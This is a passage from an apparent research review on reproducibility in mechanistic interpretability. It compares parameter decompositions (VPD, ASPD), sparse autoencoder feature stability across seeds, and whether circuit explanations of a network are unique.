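Targeted decomposition gives more consistent results. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same four-layer model twice, with different seeds, for "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". They matched each active subcomponent with the one in the other run whose rank-one matrix had the highest cosine similarity to its own, then compared the read and write vectors of each pair. Both agreed strongly overall, especially the read vectors. As a baseline, they compared the first run with an untrained version of the second.

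They also decomposed the model for each prompt alone. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one single-prompt run: 18 only for "numpy", 19 only for "pandas" and 32 for both. This check is useful because it changes the targets as well as the run, and the subcomponents for the two prompts together should mostly be those for each prompt alone.

However, the task is much easier than a full decomposition, partly because pieces that always act together on the two prompts can merge. Vigouroux and Sharkey compare their cosines with VPD's 0.48 and 0.51, but VPD's developers matched read and write vectors separately, and their decomposition had to cover general text. The better agreement may come more from the narrow target than from the method. The narrow target may be an advantage when comparing with a hand-built circuit, since such circuits also concern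 narrow sets of prompts.

Runs may differ for harmless reasons, for example because they split a higher-rank mechanism arbitrarily or because query and key vectors drift together. Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect a similar drift in what one MLP matrix writes to the neurons and what the next reads from them. Other differences are errors, which occur, for instance, when training stops too early or when the parts reproduce the output through a computation that the model doesn't use.

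Backup mechanisms could also cause disagreement. Vigouroux and Sharkey look for them by removing a subcomponent from the full model and, separately, from the pared-down circuit. If the removal clearly harms the circuit but hardly affects the full model, something outside the circuit is probably doing the same job. They validated the test on a toy network with two attention layers that can each copy a number. During training, they switched off each layer's contribution at random 40% of the time, so both layers had to learn the task. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents. In such a network, two runs of the decomposition could keep different layers and still reproduce the output, while someone tracing the circuit by hand might list both layers.

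### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Researchers have studied this question for longer with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change between two seeds. Paulo and Belrose's later paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reports less reassuring results from runs that used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

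Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

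Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Earlier work had found that over 90% of features recurred in GPT-2, but it used smaller dictionaries and an older SAE architecture, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable.

Features that don't recur across runs can still have convincing labels. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only one SAE would have had no reason to suspect that the feature depended on the seed.

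A larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), found more agreement. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 75% of the time, a feature from one run had a counterpart in another, meaning a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The share may be higher than Paulo and Belrose's because the dictionary is smaller and the model and layer are different. The matching rule is also looser because it ignores the encoder. It lets several features share a counterpart, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same matches.

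The unstable features, those that didn't recur, also mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. They used this ratio because unstable features are active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

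Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the unstable features of different runs occupy the same region of activation space but divide it differently. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked almost as well in others, which supports this. Their comparison of subspaces is harder to interpret because the unstable features span an effective 59–65% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of any direction's squared length.

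These results concern dictionaries of activations, so they can't establish how stable a weight decomposition is. But they suggest reporting a recurrence rate for every part, which would show whether a subset of VPD's parts is stable despite the low average.

### Two teams, two verdicts on VPD

The VPD and ASPD teams both used an intruder test to measure how interpretable the parts are. A language model is given several text examples that activate one part, plus one that doesn't belong, and has to pick out the intruder. Guessing scores 0.20 in both versions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that, when only causal importances above 0.1 count as active, VPD subcomponents score about as well as transcoder features trained on each layer's output and better than those trained on the final output.

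Cao and colleagues trained VPD themselves on one matrix in each of three pretrained models and compared it with ASPD and with a transcoder adapted to a single weight matrix. The edit scores in the table measure how selectively the deletion of chosen pieces affects one target feature. Deleting random pieces gives a score of 1.

| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
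| Intruder test, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Intruder test, transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Intruder test, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Intruder test, VPD with importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Edit score, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Edit score, transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Edit score, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. With the threshold that VPD's developers recommend, VPD scores 0.53 on GPT-2 small and the transcoder scores 0.54, which fits the developers' finding. The teams disagree about the edits and about the two larger models, which VPD's developers did not test.

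Cao and colleagues decomposed an MLP input matrix in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B. The comparison therefore varies layer and matrix type as well as model size, and one matrix may not represent the rest of its model. VPD's developers had trained their decomposition on all 24 matrices of their model together.

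Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's failure to the distance between the matrix and the final output, where VPD gets most of its training signal. In a deep model, masking one matrix may barely change the output, so training provides little information about which pieces are needed. To test this, they added a loss for reproducing the matrix's own output. Intruder scores rose only slightly, to 0.25 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.24 on Qwen-3-8B. Applying the threshold as well raised them to 0.38 and 0.34, both clearly above chance. The Gemma-2-2B score is also higher than the transcoder's 0.29. The failure therefore depends partly on the training recipe and on what counts as active.

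Tuning is another possible cause. Cao and colleagues used the same VPD loss weights for all three models. On Gemma-2-2B, the sets of tokens that activate two VPD pieces had an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD, so the VPD run may have failed to become sparse. Cao and colleagues noticed that VPD's sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong, and tried adjusting it automatically. This didn't help on Qwen-3-8B, where VPD scored 0.20 with the adjustment and 0.22 without it. They made a real effort to make VPD work, but a rival team has less reason than VPD's developers to keep searching for good settings.

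The evidence is mixed on whether requiring unneeded pieces to be removable makes the pieces harder to interpret. When Cao and colleagues added a random-ablation loss to their transcoder, its intruder score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. But removing the ablation losses from the version of VPD with the extra reconstruction loss lowered the score on GPT-2 small and raised it only slightly on the other two models.

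The edit test also suits ASPD and the transcoder better than VPD. It measures how an edit changes the features of an SAE trained on the output of the chosen matrix. ASPD and the transcoder are trained to reproduce that output, while VPD doesn't have to reproduce the parts that later layers don't use. A VPD edit might therefore disturb many SAE features and still have a specific effect on the model's predictions. A fairer test would also measure the change in those predictions.

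Vigouroux and Sharkey used a targeted decomposition to edit a 12-layer model. They found pieces specific to "numpy" or "pandas" and removed them, which erased the chosen completion while leaving the output on other text almost unchanged. They also swapped the write directions of matching pieces, after which the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". They tried the swap on only two pairs of pieces. Decomposition with adversarial masks can therefore produce precise edits in a model deeper than four layers, but the evidence covers only two memorised phrases and a model about the size of GPT-2 small.

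None of this is independent replication of VPD. Sharkey helped develop it, Cao and colleagues have a competing method, and the GPT-2 small experiments in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* used the earlier method, SPD. An informative next step would be for a third team to run ASPD and VPD on the original four-layer model, using VPD's published code and settings, and then on every matrix of a larger model.

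### Whether a circuit explanation is unique

Hand-built analyses have no random seed, but their results can also vary. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues ask whether a network's behaviour has only one valid mechanistic explanation. They distinguish two ways of looking for an explanation. Researchers can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did with the indirect object task. Or they can start with a candidate algorithm and search the network's activations for places that change as the algorithm's variables should.

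In the experiments, different circuits in one network reproduced its behaviour, and a single circuit had more than one valid interpretation. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm matched different subspaces of the network's activations.

Some ambiguity about how to interpret a circuit comes from a lack of evidence, and better tests can reduce it. For example, the position signal in a language model's indirect object circuit had two interpretations that Kissane and colleagues could tell apart only by using new sentences.

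Other ambiguity remains however many prompts researchers try, as when two circuits in a network can each do a task alone. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, and refer to a framework that requires validation by several complementary criteria. A hand-built circuit and a decomposition's subcomponents can likewise both pass their tests and still differ.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) introduces an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is, and demonstrates it on toy and pretrained language models. The algorithm compares different models, whereas this section is about whether two descriptions of the same model are equivalent.

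### When people disagree about one network

Human analysts have already given different accounts of the same network. The lists of 26 heads and three heads for the indirect object task can both be correct, because they were made to answer different questions. The accounts of the position signal and of the compressed-computation network conflict more directly, because later researchers revised earlier claims about what the parts do.

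In each case, the later researchers knew the earlier account and set out to test or extend it. That is a good way to find mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often two people would reach the same explanation independently. Two teams could measure this by analysing the same model and behaviour with the same performance metric, without sharing results until both had finished. They could then compare the heads they chose, the roles they assigned and their predictions for new ablations.

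Such a comparison would also need a chance baseline. Two random lists of 26 heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small would share between four and five heads on average. A decomposition that recovered only five of either team's heads would clearly be worse than a second analyst if the teams shared 20, but expecting it to recover all 26 would be unreasonable if the teams shared only ten.
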